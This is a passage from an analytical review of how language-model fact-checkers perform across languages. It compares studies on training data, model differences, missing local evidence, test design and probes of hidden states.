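The health claims are the same in every language, so we can directly check whether accuracy rises with the amount of training text in a language. The next table shows accuracy when models are given only the document. AfriqueQwen-14B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, was also given three examples.

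| | Web text (MB) | Health, GPT-5.2 | Health, AfriqueQwen-14B | Culture and news, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2,400 | 85% | 76% | 71% |
| Hausa | 630 | 83% | 73% | 82% |
| Amharic | 509 | 87% | 74% | 84% |
| Shona | 266 | 85% | 72% | 74% |
| isiZulu | 257 | 81% | 72% | 69% |
| Igbo | 251 | 84% | 71% | 85% |
| Yoruba | 239 | 82% | 71% | 81% |
| Oromo | 88 | 83% | 73% | 87% |
| Twi | 25 | 79% | 55% | 92% |
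| Wolof | 5 | 77% | 49% | 71% |

On the health claims, GPT-5.2 tends to be more accurate in languages with more text. The rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. This is the best support for the first view in either dataset. However, accuracy seems to fall sharply below some threshold of text rather than decline steadily. AfriqueQwen-14B does about as well in Oromo as in Hausa, which has seven times as much text, but much worse in Twi and Wolof. Ten languages are too few to show where such a threshold lies.

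The pattern disappears in the culture and news half. GPT-5.2 was right on 92% of Twi claims and 71% of Swahili ones, although Swahili has almost a hundred times as much text. In this half, as in X-Fact, the claims differ between languages, and those differences seem to outweigh any effect of the amount of text.

On the same set of health claims, GPT-5.2 got 12% wrong in English and 23% wrong in Wolof. A Wolof speaker would therefore get nearly twice as many wrong verdicts, even though the model's scores look good in every language.

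#### Marked evidence and fine-tuning

Marking the key sentences often did not help. It lowered GPT-5.2's African-language average on health claims from 83% to 79%, but raised Llama-3-70B's from 51% to 58%. In Amharic, it cut Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on health claims from 72% to 40%, but raised its accuracy on culture and news claims from 60% to 81%.

Azime and colleagues infer from the small average effect that models rely on what they already know. The experiment doesn't show this, because the models had the full document in the prompt both times and never had to verify claims without it. The comparison tests whether highlighting helps, and the researchers' error analysis gives a simpler account of its effect. With sentences marked, models labeled fewer unsupported claims as supported, and in the health half they also answered "not enough information" more often.

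The team then fine-tuned AfriqueQwen-14B on 2,328 claims from both halves. The best method was a variant of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model. It raised the average for African languages on health claims from 34% to 60% with marked sentences and to 47% without them, so the trained model had learned to use the marking. On culture and news claims, it reached about 50% either way. Retraining all of the model's weights left it at chance.

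These gains are real, but the same model reached 77% with three examples in the prompt, well above any fine-tuning result. The researchers did not tune their training settings, and full fine-tuning left the score exactly where it began, which suggests that the training run went wrong.

### Measuring inequality across nine languages

An average gap doesn't show how much a verifier's performance varies between languages. *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026) tests this variation with 4,500 claims in nine languages from six language families. The tests covered verdicts as well as following instructions, producing evidence and scoring how much a claim deserves checking. Performance was higher in languages with more resources, as the first view predicts.

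The study borrows four measures, two of them familiar from research on income. Let x₁ to xₙ be a model's scores in n languages, with mean μ. The standard deviation σ is the typical distance from the mean, and the others are

coefficient of variation = σ / μ,

Gini coefficient = the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i and j, divided by 2n²μ,

Theil index = the average of (xᵢ / μ) × ln(xᵢ / μ).

The Gini formula counts each pair of languages in both orders. All four measures are zero when every language gets the same score. The last three are relative to the mean, so a 10-point spread gives a higher value when scores are low.

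The AfrIFact results show why inequality measures should be read alongside the scores themselves. On the health claims, with the document alone and no examples, the coefficient of variation across all 11 languages is 0.19 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.04 for GPT-5.2, which matches the impression that GPT-5.2 performs more evenly. AfriqueQwen-14B has the lowest coefficient of the three, 0.004, because it is guessing in every language.

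The study tried to reduce the disparities with fine-tuning and with prompts that confine the model to a set role. Both reduced them, but fine-tuning reduced them more, particularly in scoring whether claims deserve checking, a task that comes before any verdict.

### Bad reading or bad format?

The main objection to this view comes from AfriqueQwen-14B's chance scores. Three examples took the model from 35% to 84% in Hausa, and a model that can't read Hausa won't learn it from three examples. It must already have been able to read the claims, but it needed the examples to work out what the task required.

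Without examples and with sentences marked, AfriqueQwen-14B scored exactly 33.24% in English, Amharic, Oromo, Shona, Twi and Wolof. A model gets identical scores by giving the same label to almost every claim, in a test where each label covers about a third of them. It did this in English too, so a shortage of African text can hardly explain the failure. Prompt wording also mattered, as switching between the three prompts typically changed Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on Hausa and Swahili health claims by around 10 points. Chance-level scores without examples are therefore weak evidence for the first view, and so are the Bengali replies in the X-Fact study.

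Defenders of the view can answer that fixing the format doesn't close the gap between languages. For AfriqueQwen-14B, it revealed one. The model was equally useless in English and the African languages before it was given examples, but scored 15 points higher in English afterward, with Twi and Wolof far behind the rest. In the African languages, Gemma-3-27B barely gained from the examples and stayed 30 points below its English score. On X-Fact, Qwen gave a valid label more than 99% of the time and still scored under 13 in Arabic, Georgian and Bengali, though the claims differ between languages, which makes those scores harder to compare.

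*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) also supports this view. Eight models judged the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and scored 0.046 AUROC higher in English on average, with gaps of more than 0.1 for the two smallest models. Overusing one label would not by itself produce a gap in AUROC.

The reply works, but the remaining gap is smaller than the chance scores suggested. For GPT-5.2 it is about 6 points on health claims, and part of that could come from translation errors in the claims rather than poor reading. Those errors may well be most common in Twi and Wolof, where the gap is widest.

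## Second view: the gap belongs to particular models and can be trained away

With three examples in the prompt, the gap between English and the African languages on AfrIFact's health claims was 30 points for Gemma-3-27B but only 6 for GPT-5.2. On the second view, the gap differs between models because it depends on what each developer put into the training data, so a developer can also remove it. If language models were inherently bad at Hausa or Igbo, the gap should be about the same size for every model.

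The view looks strongest when the models being compared are about the same size. Shah gave two small models the same claims with the same unaltered evidence, and got these accuracies:

| | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 70.5% | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 63.7% | 46.8% | 34.2% |

Llama's language gap in Romanian is 62 points and Qwen's is 24. Qwen did better in German than in English. A shortage of text can hardly explain Llama's gap, because the web has far more Greek and Romanian text than Hausa or Igbo. A more likely cause is that Llama 3.1 officially supports German but not Greek or Romanian. Shah also attributes Qwen's lead to better multilingual training data.

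However, Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct answer, so Llama may have understood the Romanian evidence fairly well but answered "not enough evidence" too often. That would also be a fault of one particular model, but in choosing labels rather than in reading Romanian.

AfrIFact allows a cleaner comparison, because Qwen-3-14B and AfriqueQwen-14B are the same size and differ mainly in AfriqueQwen's extra training on African languages. When given three examples, AfriqueQwen averaged 30 points higher than Qwen in those languages and scored well above the much larger Llama-3-70B. It also scored higher in English, so the gap between English and the African languages shrank less than the African scores alone suggest, from 27 points to 15.

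### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

The best evidence that the gap is smaller in larger models comes from *Fair Fact-Checking*, which tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. If its overall gap of 0.046 AUROC is a plain average over the models, leaving out the two smallest reduces it to about 0.02. But the models come from five families, so the small ones may differ from the large ones in training as well as in size.

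Within one model family, increasing size can widen the gap between English and other languages. On AfrIFact's health claims, Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters scored 18 points higher in English than the 12-billion version, but only 7 points higher on average in African languages. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with extra size helping less when the documents were in the language of the question than when they were in English.

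Increasing model size did little for search either. When Azime and colleagues searched documents in all 11 languages for health claims, a Qwen search model's average score in the African languages rose only from 0.09 to 0.11 as its size increased from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the gap to English grew slightly. AfriE5, a small model adapted to African languages, did best in that test, scoring about twice as high as a general multilingual model of the same type. But on culture and news claims, AfriE5 scored lower than the general model (0.49 against 0.53).

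So the view is right about training more often than it is right about scale.

### Accuracy among the claims a model agrees to judge

Declining to answer can also make a model's gap look small. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that 174 fact-checking organisations had already judged. It included only claims with a clear rating, 2,033 true and 2,967 false. The models got no evidence, so this was closed-book verification.

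Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users. They gave the claim and asked "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" in the claim's language. The fourth told the model, in English, to act as a professional fact-checker and to give a verdict only when absolutely certain. For the user-style prompts, two annotators sorted every reply into "true", "false" or "other". "Other" covered hedges such as "probably true", refusals, and replies in which the model could not verify the claim.

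The researchers then computed two main scores:

selective accuracy = correct verdicts / definite verdicts,

certainty rate = definite verdicts / all claims.

Multiplying them gives the share of all claims that a model judged correctly. The table shows three of the models with the fact-checker prompt.

| | Selective accuracy | Certainty rate | Correct verdicts, of all claims | Wrong verdicts, of all claims |
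|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | about 60% | 88% | about 53% | about 35% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 38% | 34% | 4% |
| o1-preview | 84% | 72% | 60% | 12% |

GPT-4o rarely gave a wrong verdict, but it left most claims unjudged, and Llama-2 7B judged more claims correctly. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Qazi and colleagues also report a score that counts every abstention as a success, so a model that never answered would get 100%.

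They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less able people overrate themselves, but the data don't establish that the models overrate themselves. A certainty rate measures how often a model commits to an answer, which may result from its training in style or safety rather than from any estimate of its own ability.

#### Hindi claims and southern claims

Selective accuracy differed little between languages, falling by up to 4.3% from English to Portuguese or Hindi. The certainty rate fell much further, according to the counts in the paper's supplement. These percentages combine the three user-style prompts.

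| Certainty rate | English | Portuguese | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 41% | 32% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 27% | 22% | 19% |
| Llama-2 70B | 72% | 64% | 39% | 31% |
| Llama-2 7B | 79% | 82% | 68% | 45% |

A Hindi speaker who asked GPT-4o about a claim was about half as likely as an English speaker to get a verdict. Even if the verdicts were equally accurate in both languages, the Hindi speaker would get about half as many correct ones. Selective accuracy doesn't measure this loss, because it counts only the claims that got a verdict.

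Some of the difference may come from the claims and the annotation rather than from how well the models read Hindi. The claims differ between languages, and a model without access to images can't judge a claim about what a photo shows. The annotators also read non-English replies in Google's English translation, which could make a firm answer sound hedged.

The comparison between regions also shows that the gap differs by model. Qazi and colleagues drew 1,000 claims relevant to the Global North and 1,000 relevant to the Global South, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each set. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 51% of the northern claims but only 22% of the southern ones. Its selective accuracy was just 3.9% lower on the southern claims, a difference that chance could explain. Llama-2 7B gave verdicts on 96% of the northern claims and 87% of the southern ones, but its accuracy was significantly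 lower on the southern claims.

Results from o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, give the second view some support. The model gave verdicts on 78% of northern claims and 64% of southern ones, a gap about half as large as GPT-4o's. OpenAI released the two models months apart, yet they handled southern claims quite differently. At the time, o1-preview cost about $89 per 1,000 claims, compared with about $2 for GPT-4o.

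All nine models are now old. The newest, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the same loss could go unnoticed in any newer test that reports accuracy without the share of unanswered claims.

### GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 against a compact model

Amatya and Setty tested more recent models. They compared Factiverse's small fine-tuned verifiers with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B, all prompted with examples. Factiverse is their own product, and its training data are not public.

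The study covers 114 languages, but only for deciding whether a sentence is worth checking, and it uses sentences machine-translated from English for that task. The verdict test covers 28 languages, with 300 claim-evidence pairs in each, divided equally among "supports", "refutes" and "mixed", so random guessing would score about 0.33 macro-F1.

| Verdicts, macro-F1 | English | Average over the 28 languages |
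|---|---|---|
| Factiverse's fine-tuned mmBERT | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.60 |

These results partly support the second view. The prompted models do about as well across the 28 languages as in English, so a large gap is clearly not inevitable. But training can also create a gap. The model with the most training for the task has by far the largest one, 0.18, and fine-tuning seems to have helped it most in English, perhaps because the training data included more English.

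The near-zero gaps are less certain than they look. With 300 English examples, chance alone can move an English score by about 5 points either way. The claims also differ between languages, and an average over 28 languages can hide very low scores in a few of them. Amatya and Setty publish no scores by language group and mention only a few languages by name. These include Amharic, Akan and Hindi, where GPT-5.2 and Claude beat the small fine-tuned model by wide margins. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the small model holds up better in low-resource languages.

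The results for spotting claims are even harder to use. Averaged over the 114 languages, Claude scored 0.75, the Factiverse model 0.73, GPT-5.2 0.68 and Qwen3-8B 0.47. In English, the Factiverse model scored 0.90, while every prompted model scored below its average. In the error analysis, GPT-5.2 falls from 0.85 in English to 0.42 in Nepali, but in the results table its English score is 0.62. At least one of those English figures must be wrong or come from a different sample, so the size of the drop in Nepali is uncertain.

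The study does establish that a small model can compete on price. The fine-tuned verifier costs less than a cent per 1,000 verdicts, against roughly $0.70 for GPT-5.2 and $5.40 for Claude. The differences in average accuracy across languages between it and those two models could be due to chance.

### Training on native text or on translations

Training a model to close the gap would require labelled claims, and few exist outside English. One option is to translate existing ones. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, compared this with a method that uses no training claims in the target language.

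FactNet links facts in Wikidata, a public database, to the passages that state them in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. The researchers used templates to generate claims from those facts and made false ones by swapping in a wrong value, such as another date. They trained an XLM-R-based verifier on claims in ten widely used languages, including English, German, Japanese and Chinese. For comparison, they machine-translated the same claims into each target language and trained an identical model on the translations. They then tested both models on real claims from X-Fact.

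| Macro-F1 on X-Fact | Trained on translated claims | Trained on FactNet's ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.351 | 0.437 |
| Turkish | 0.372 | 0.448 |
| Indonesian | 0.401 | 0.472 |
| Hindi | 0.389 | 0.458 |
| Polish | 0.398 | 0.461 |
| Dutch | 0.421 | 0.483 |
| Average of all seven languages tested | 0.387 | 0.462 |

The model that had seen no Arabic claims in this training beat the one trained on translated Arabic claims by almost 9 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that translation errors can leave the model trained on mislabelled claims. For example, if a translator turns "nearly 500" into "more than 500", a supported claim may become a refuted one but keep its old label. The gain was largest in Arabic and smallest in Dutch, which fits that explanation, since machine translation into Dutch is usually better.

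This is good evidence that the skill of checking a claim against evidence transfers between languages. XLM-R had already learned all these languages from ordinary text, and training in ten of them apparently taught it a task it could also do in others. That won't help much in a language the model has barely learned, and none of the languages tested has as little text available as Twi or Wolof. X-Fact also has no English claims, so although scores rose, the experiment can't show whether the language gap narrowed.

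It also doesn't show that translated training data are useless. Shen and colleagues did not report a baseline with no task training, so training on translated claims may still be better than none.

### Strong models in the smallest languages

The view's boldest prediction is that a good enough model should do well even in languages with almost no text. Few studies test a strong verifier in such languages. The clearest examples are GPT-5.2's results in Twi and Wolof on AfrIFact, along with its lead over the compact model in Akan, the language group that includes Twi. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest models in any of these multilingual verdict tests, and both already have successors.

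Researchers often test older or smaller models even in new work. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) reports results on general language tasks for models such as Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1. Every model did better in English than on average in the African languages, but Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. *ORBIT* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL 4B, a small, 4-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text, to verify claims, with claims and evidence in every combination of nine languages. The model's performance held up with evidence in Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese or Japanese, but was close to guessing with evidence in Māori or Tigrinya. This doesn't show that a much stronger model would fail in those two languages too.

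No fact-checking study tests several companies' models in very small languages, but a reading-comprehension study does. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested five models from five laboratories, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on articles in 18 languages, among them Fon, Aymara and Quechua. The questions and answers were always in English. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in a great many languages, so the content was the same in each language.

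All five models did worse outside English. On the more demanding questions, the average score was 0.456 with English articles and about 0.08 lower across the 16 target languages. Portuguese, which has plenty of text, was already 0.061 below English, so the drop may not be a problem with language models in general, even though all five showed it.

The scoring may explain much of that first drop. It counts words shared with an English reference answer, and a model reading an English article can copy the right words. With Portuguese as the baseline instead, the average gap for the other languages was just 0.016. Da Silva and Eicher found larger gaps in languages with fewer resources, although Swahili did better than Portuguese. They found no clear link with non-Latin scripts or with how finely a model splits text into tokens. Shcharbakova and colleagues had suspected that such splitting was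 a cause on X-Fact.

A small gap in all five models fits a moderate version of the second view, in which training determines the size of the gap but has not yet removed it. GPT-5.2's remaining gap on AfrIFact's health claims also fits this version.

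## Third view: the gap comes from missing evidence, local knowledge and uneven tests

On the third view, much of the gap comes from outside the model, not from too little training text or badly chosen training data. People mostly write in Wolof about Senegal and in Hausa about Nigeria and Niger, so a verifier may do badly on Wolof claims because of their subject, Senegal, rather than their language. If only one local radio station reported a mayor's resignation, a claim about it is hard to check in any language, even after a perfect translation into English. The test can also contribute to the gap, because its claims may be harder in one language than in another.

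If this view is right, verifiers should do worse on English claims about places that few sources cover than on English claims about the United States. The difference should nearly disappear once the verifier has a page with the relevant evidence.

### Six hundred statements in English

In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions on 600 statements from 2017 to 2023. Half of the statements were true, and 100 came from each of six regions. They group Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, and North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, though Asia-Pacific includes countries of both kinds.

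Most of the statements come from a set collected in English for *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers found too few usable English statements for Latin America, so a fluent speaker translated some from Portuguese and Spanish. The statements therefore vary by region but are all in English.

Each model judged every statement three times: from memory, as an agent that could look up Wikipedia pages, and with a relevant article in the prompt. It could answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong. Each cell in the table gives accuracy for the Global North, then the Global South.

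| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 75% / 55% | 92% / 78% | 89% / 75% |
| With Wikipedia | 42% / 23% | 63% / 34% | 88% / 72% |
| With the article | 99.7% / 97.7% | 99.0% / 98.3% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

From memory, the models scored 14 to 19 points lower on southern statements, even though the language was the same. Either they knew less about those regions or the southern statements were harder. In a test that compared English claims about North America with Hausa claims about Nigeria, this difference would appear as part of the language gap.

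Coelho and colleagues report that adding Wikipedia widened the gap for Claude and Llama. Claude's doubled to 29 points and Llama's grew by less than 3, while GPT-4o's stayed at 19. The bigger effect was that GPT-4o and Claude answered "unclear" more often. GPT-4o did so 184 times from memory and 396 times with Wikipedia, and Claude went from 49 to 285. When Claude gave a verdict, it was right 92% of the time in both conditions, and GPT-4o's figure rose from 94% to 97%. Wikipedia rarely misled these two models. More often, it seems to have had nothing on the statement, and the models then answered "unclear". The true statements came from ordinary news stories, many of them too minor for an encyclopedia, and GPT-4o called 213 of those 300 "unclear".

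With the article in the prompt, the gap was 2 points or less, or between two and six statements out of 300. Chance could explain a gap that small in any one model. This result is the best evidence for the third view, but the task was very easy. The article was the fact-check that debunked the statement if it was false, and the news story the researchers had taken it from if it was true. Every score was close to 100%, which left little room for a gap, so the result doesn't show that models weigh ordinary, partial evidence about Africa as well as they weigh evidence about Europe.

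Missing evidence can't explain every gap, though. On AfrIFact's health claims, Gemma-3-27B scored far lower in African languages than in English even with the evidence in the prompt, so weaker models do have trouble with the languages themselves. GPT-5.2's gap on those claims was small, so finding the evidence may well be the bigger problem for it in practice.

### Finding an earlier fact-check

The most useful page a verifier can find is a fact-check of the same claim, but many languages have very few fact-checks. *Community Notes* (2025) counted the organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main standards body. Fifty-nine write mainly in English, while 24 languages have only one organisation each. The only fact-check of a post in one of those languages will often be in a different language.

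*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tests how well seven open models match posts with fact-checks. A search model picked out likely fact-checks from MultiClaim for posts in 20 languages, and six annotators marked whether each was relevant to its post. The resulting dataset, AMC-16K, has 16,000 labelled pairs. In half of them, the post and the fact-check are in the same language, while the rest cover 20 combinations of different languages, such as Slovak posts with English fact-checks.

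Mistral Large, given ten worked examples, reached a macro-F1 of 82 when the languages matched and 81 when they differed. Averaged over all prompts, scores fell from 74 to 69 for the four larger models and from 67 to 63 for the three smaller ones. A language mismatch therefore lowers scores, but only slightly for a good model given examples.

Among the same-language pairs, scores were lowest in Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. If the only problem were that the models couldn't read these languages, machine-translating everything into English should have removed most of the differences between languages. Vykopal and colleagues found that differences persisted, and they suggest that the material in some languages is harder, for instance because it covers a different range of topics. Translation errors might partly explain the result for Burmese, but they are less likely to explain the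 results for Slavic languages, which translation software handles well.

The share of relevant pairs was 16% overall but more than 30% in English, Malay, Portuguese and German, and that difference alone can change a macro-F1 score.

Vykopal and colleagues read 420 wrong answers and found that about 65% came from treating a shared topic as a match. For example, a model might pair a post about one vaccine rumour with a fact-check of another.

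#### Retrieval bias

The search before this step has a similar weakness. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) defines retrieval bias as a search model's tendency to return some fact-checked claims more often than others, regardless of their relevance to the post.

A multilingual search model called E5, tested on 1,239 MultiClaim posts, put the right fact-check first for 39% of posts and in the top 20 for 89%. COVID-19 and vaccines were the subject of 23% of the posts but 50% of the fact-checks returned. They also made up 45% of the wrong first results and 23% of the right ones. Politics was the subject of 22% of the posts but only 9% of the fact-checks returned. Someone asking about a local politician may therefore get a page of fact-checks about well-known pandemic rumours. The most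 common first result, returned for 12 posts, was a scrap of JavaScript that had ended up in the database.

These figures probably overstate the bias. MultiClaim links a post only to fact-checks that mention it, so a relevant fact-check from another organisation counts as wrong. Fact-checkers in many countries debunked the same COVID rumours, so some of the COVID results counted as wrong may be relevant. The database may also contain so much about COVID that even an unbiased search would return a lot of it.

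Adding Qwen3 8B to judge the results raised the share of posts for which the first choice was right from 39% to 63%, but adding Llama 3.1 8B brought no improvement.

### Searching the live web

Recent news often has no fact-check yet, and a verifier depends on what a web search returns. Latin America is a good place to study this because Spanish has plenty of text online, so a lack of Spanish text can't explain any shortage of local evidence.

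*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested three search engines and four models with web search, including GPT-4o mini and Grok 3, on questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries. It varied the user's location and language separately. For users in the country who asked in its language, 41% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The models' share was 4 to 12 percentage points lower.

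Seven of the nine countries are Spanish-speaking, and of those only Argentina had a domestic share that averaged more than half in every system. The share was generally higher in countries with more registered web addresses. Kerche and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, and foreign newspapers can report accurately on Peru. But a claim that only the local press has covered will be harder to check if local outlets don't appear in the results.

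In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a claim's place of origin on verdicts from the effect of its language. They collected 440 false and 400 true claims from eight parts of the world and translated every claim into all eight of the languages spoken there. Their system turned each claim into a search query, fetched five web pages and judged whether the pages supported the claim.

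Accuracy was often highest when the language matched the place, as with Nepali for claims about Nepal and Urdu for claims about Pakistan. This makes sense if the evidence about Nepal is mostly in Nepali, but it is hard to explain if the only problem is that the system is worse at reading Nepali. Igbo was an exception, since accuracy stayed low whichever region the claims were about. Khan and colleagues attribute this to how little Igbo there is on the web.

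The system also rejected many true claims, probably because five pages often did not clearly confirm them. GPT-4o had responded similarly to gaps in Wikipedia, but it could answer "unclear". When a system must choose between true and false, missing evidence leads to wrong verdicts, and this will happen most often where there is the least news coverage.

#### CommunityFact

On the social network X, volunteers can write notes that correct misleading posts, and a note becomes public once raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to turn such notes and their posts into 15,992 separate claims about politics and finance, written in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. Each claim is labelled true if the note supports it and false if the note refutes it. The researchers independently checked a sample and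 agreed with 90% of the labels.

They tested ten models on the 3,578 most recent claims. Web search helped more than anything else. Even the weakest model with search (76 macro-F1) beat the best model without it (72). The table shows results for the political claims, about 500 per language.

| Macro-F1, politics | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 66.1 |
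| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 82.4 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| Grok 4.3, no search | 54.9 | 51.7 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| Grok 4.3, search | 86.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 83.0 |

The claims differ between languages, so the scores in a row aren't strictly comparable. But each model's scores within a column can be compared fairly, because they cover the same claims. Search raised Gemini's score by 17 points in English and by only 8 to 11 in the other languages. English had been Gemini's worst language, but with search it drew level with the best. The third view predicts this if evidence for English claims is easier to find.

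The support is limited, though. Grok's extra gain in English was only 1 to 3 points, and on the finance claims all three models with web search gained most in Japanese. There were only 127 Japanese finance claims, but the result shows that search doesn't always favour English. None of the five languages is low-resource, either.

Singh and colleagues also compared the websites that the models cited with those in the notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.62 for Grok, 0.13 for GPT-5-nano and 0.04 for Gemini. Grok had an advantage because it cited about 22 pages per claim, while GPT-5-nano cited one. Many of Gemini's citations were generic Google search addresses, which can't match anything in a note. For Japanese politics, Grok cited national newspapers, and GPT-5-nano cited a Japanese fact-checking site and the health ministry, so both models can find local sources.

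The researchers then gave the models the links from the notes. Grok's score rose by 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.5, while Gemini's fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that choosing better sources improves verdicts. The test is partly circular because the labels come from the same notes as the links, yet even with that help the gains were small. For these languages, a model that can already search the web loses little by using sources other than those the volunteers chose.

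### How a test can create a gap or hide one

A test can show a language gap that doesn't exist if the mix of true and false claims differs between languages. Suppose a verifier recognises 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones in both English and Hausa. If the English test has 90 false claims and 10 true ones, and the Hausa test has 50 of each, the verifier's accuracy will be 87% in English and 75% in Hausa.

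| | English test | Hausa test |
|---|---|---|
| False claims judged correctly | 81 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| True claims judged correctly | 6 of 10 | 30 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The 12-point gap in accuracy comes entirely from the mix of labels. Macro-F1 is also misleading. It makes Hausa look better because, in the English test, the 9 false claims that the verifier labels true outnumber the 6 true claims it labels correctly. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the share of correct verdicts for each label separately, or by using AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix.

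In real test sets, the share of true claims often differs between languages, as it does in the English and German samples from EuroVerdict, partly because some fact-checking organisations write up true claims more often than others. Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) built *M4FC*, a set of claims about images in ten languages, from the work of 22 organisations. They recommend using only the English claims for training because of biases between the languages. If nearly all the claims in one language are false, a model can learn to answer "false" whenever it sees that language.

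A few claims with a rare label can also noticeably move a language's macro-F1 score. Shcharbakova and colleagues note that only 576 claims in X-Fact have the label "other". That averages 23 per language, before the claims are split into training and test sets.

The language of the instructions also affects scores. Many tests pair a foreign claim with an English prompt, which real users would rarely do. Vykopal and colleagues (2026) translated the instructions for matching posts with fact-checks into each post's language and tested six open models. On same-language pairs, the average score fell by only half a point, but some models' scores changed much more. Qwen3 14B lost 9 points when the prompt was a bare question, and Gemma 3 27B gained 11 when the prompt described the task. A test that uses only English prompts would therefore overstate how well Qwen performs relative to Gemma for people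 who write prompts in their own language.

An uneven test might even reverse a regional gap. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) asked four models for national statistics, such as patent counts, and found more made-up answers for the Global North than for the Global South. The more convincing of its two explanations is that the southern figures researchers could verify may not be typical of those countries. The other is that the scoring rule, which accepted any figure within 10% of the true one, favoured countries with small numbers. This is doubtful because the margin shrinks along with the number.

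Translating a test from English avoids most of these problems. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) translated a hand-made English set into Telugu. But such a set leaves out rumours that circulate only in Telugu, for which evidence is likely to be hardest to find. It can therefore measure how well a verifier reads Telugu but overstate how useful the verifier is to Telugu speakers.

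Tests written in English can have the same fault. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, and found that only 362 of the questions (8.4%) concern the Global South. Of those, 117 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, so almost a third of a model's score on the Global South would depend on that one kind of fact.

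## Does the model lack the fact, or fail to state it?

Suppose a model rejects the Howrah claim in English but accepts it in Turkish. It may be unable to connect the Turkish sentence with the year 1943, or it may make the connection internally and still give the wrong verdict. If the connection is missing, the model probably needs much more Turkish text, as the first view holds. If the connection is there, a small repair may be enough, which favours the second view.

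Models often fail to state facts they have stored, even when the language doesn't change. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning first.

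### Hidden states, probes and the output head

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word), and the next layer takes these lists as input. In Llama-3B, each list has 3,072 numbers. After the last layer, the output head turns the final hidden state into a score for every token the model could write next, including TRUE and FALSE.

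A linear probe is a simple classifier, separate from the language model, that takes the model's hidden states as input. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds the results, and a high total means "true". Researchers set the weights using claims with known labels, then test the probe on new claims. If it separates true claims from false ones in that test, the hidden states contain the distinction, regardless of what the output head produces.

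### The same 1,500 claims in eight languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* compares probes with verdicts in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The researchers gave the models no evidence and prompted them in the claim's language to answer with the single word TRUE or FALSE. They scored each claim by how much higher the output head scored TRUE than FALSE. They used half the claims for fitting and the other half for testing.

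The gap averages 0.046 AUROC but varies widely. Qwen-32B's gap is only 0.006, while Llama-3B falls from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. Yet a probe on Llama-3B's hidden states for the Arabic claims scored 0.871. The hidden states largely separated the true claims from the false ones, but the output head did not use that separation.

The average gap has two parts:

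language gap = (probe in English − probe in L) + (read-out loss in L − read-out loss in English),

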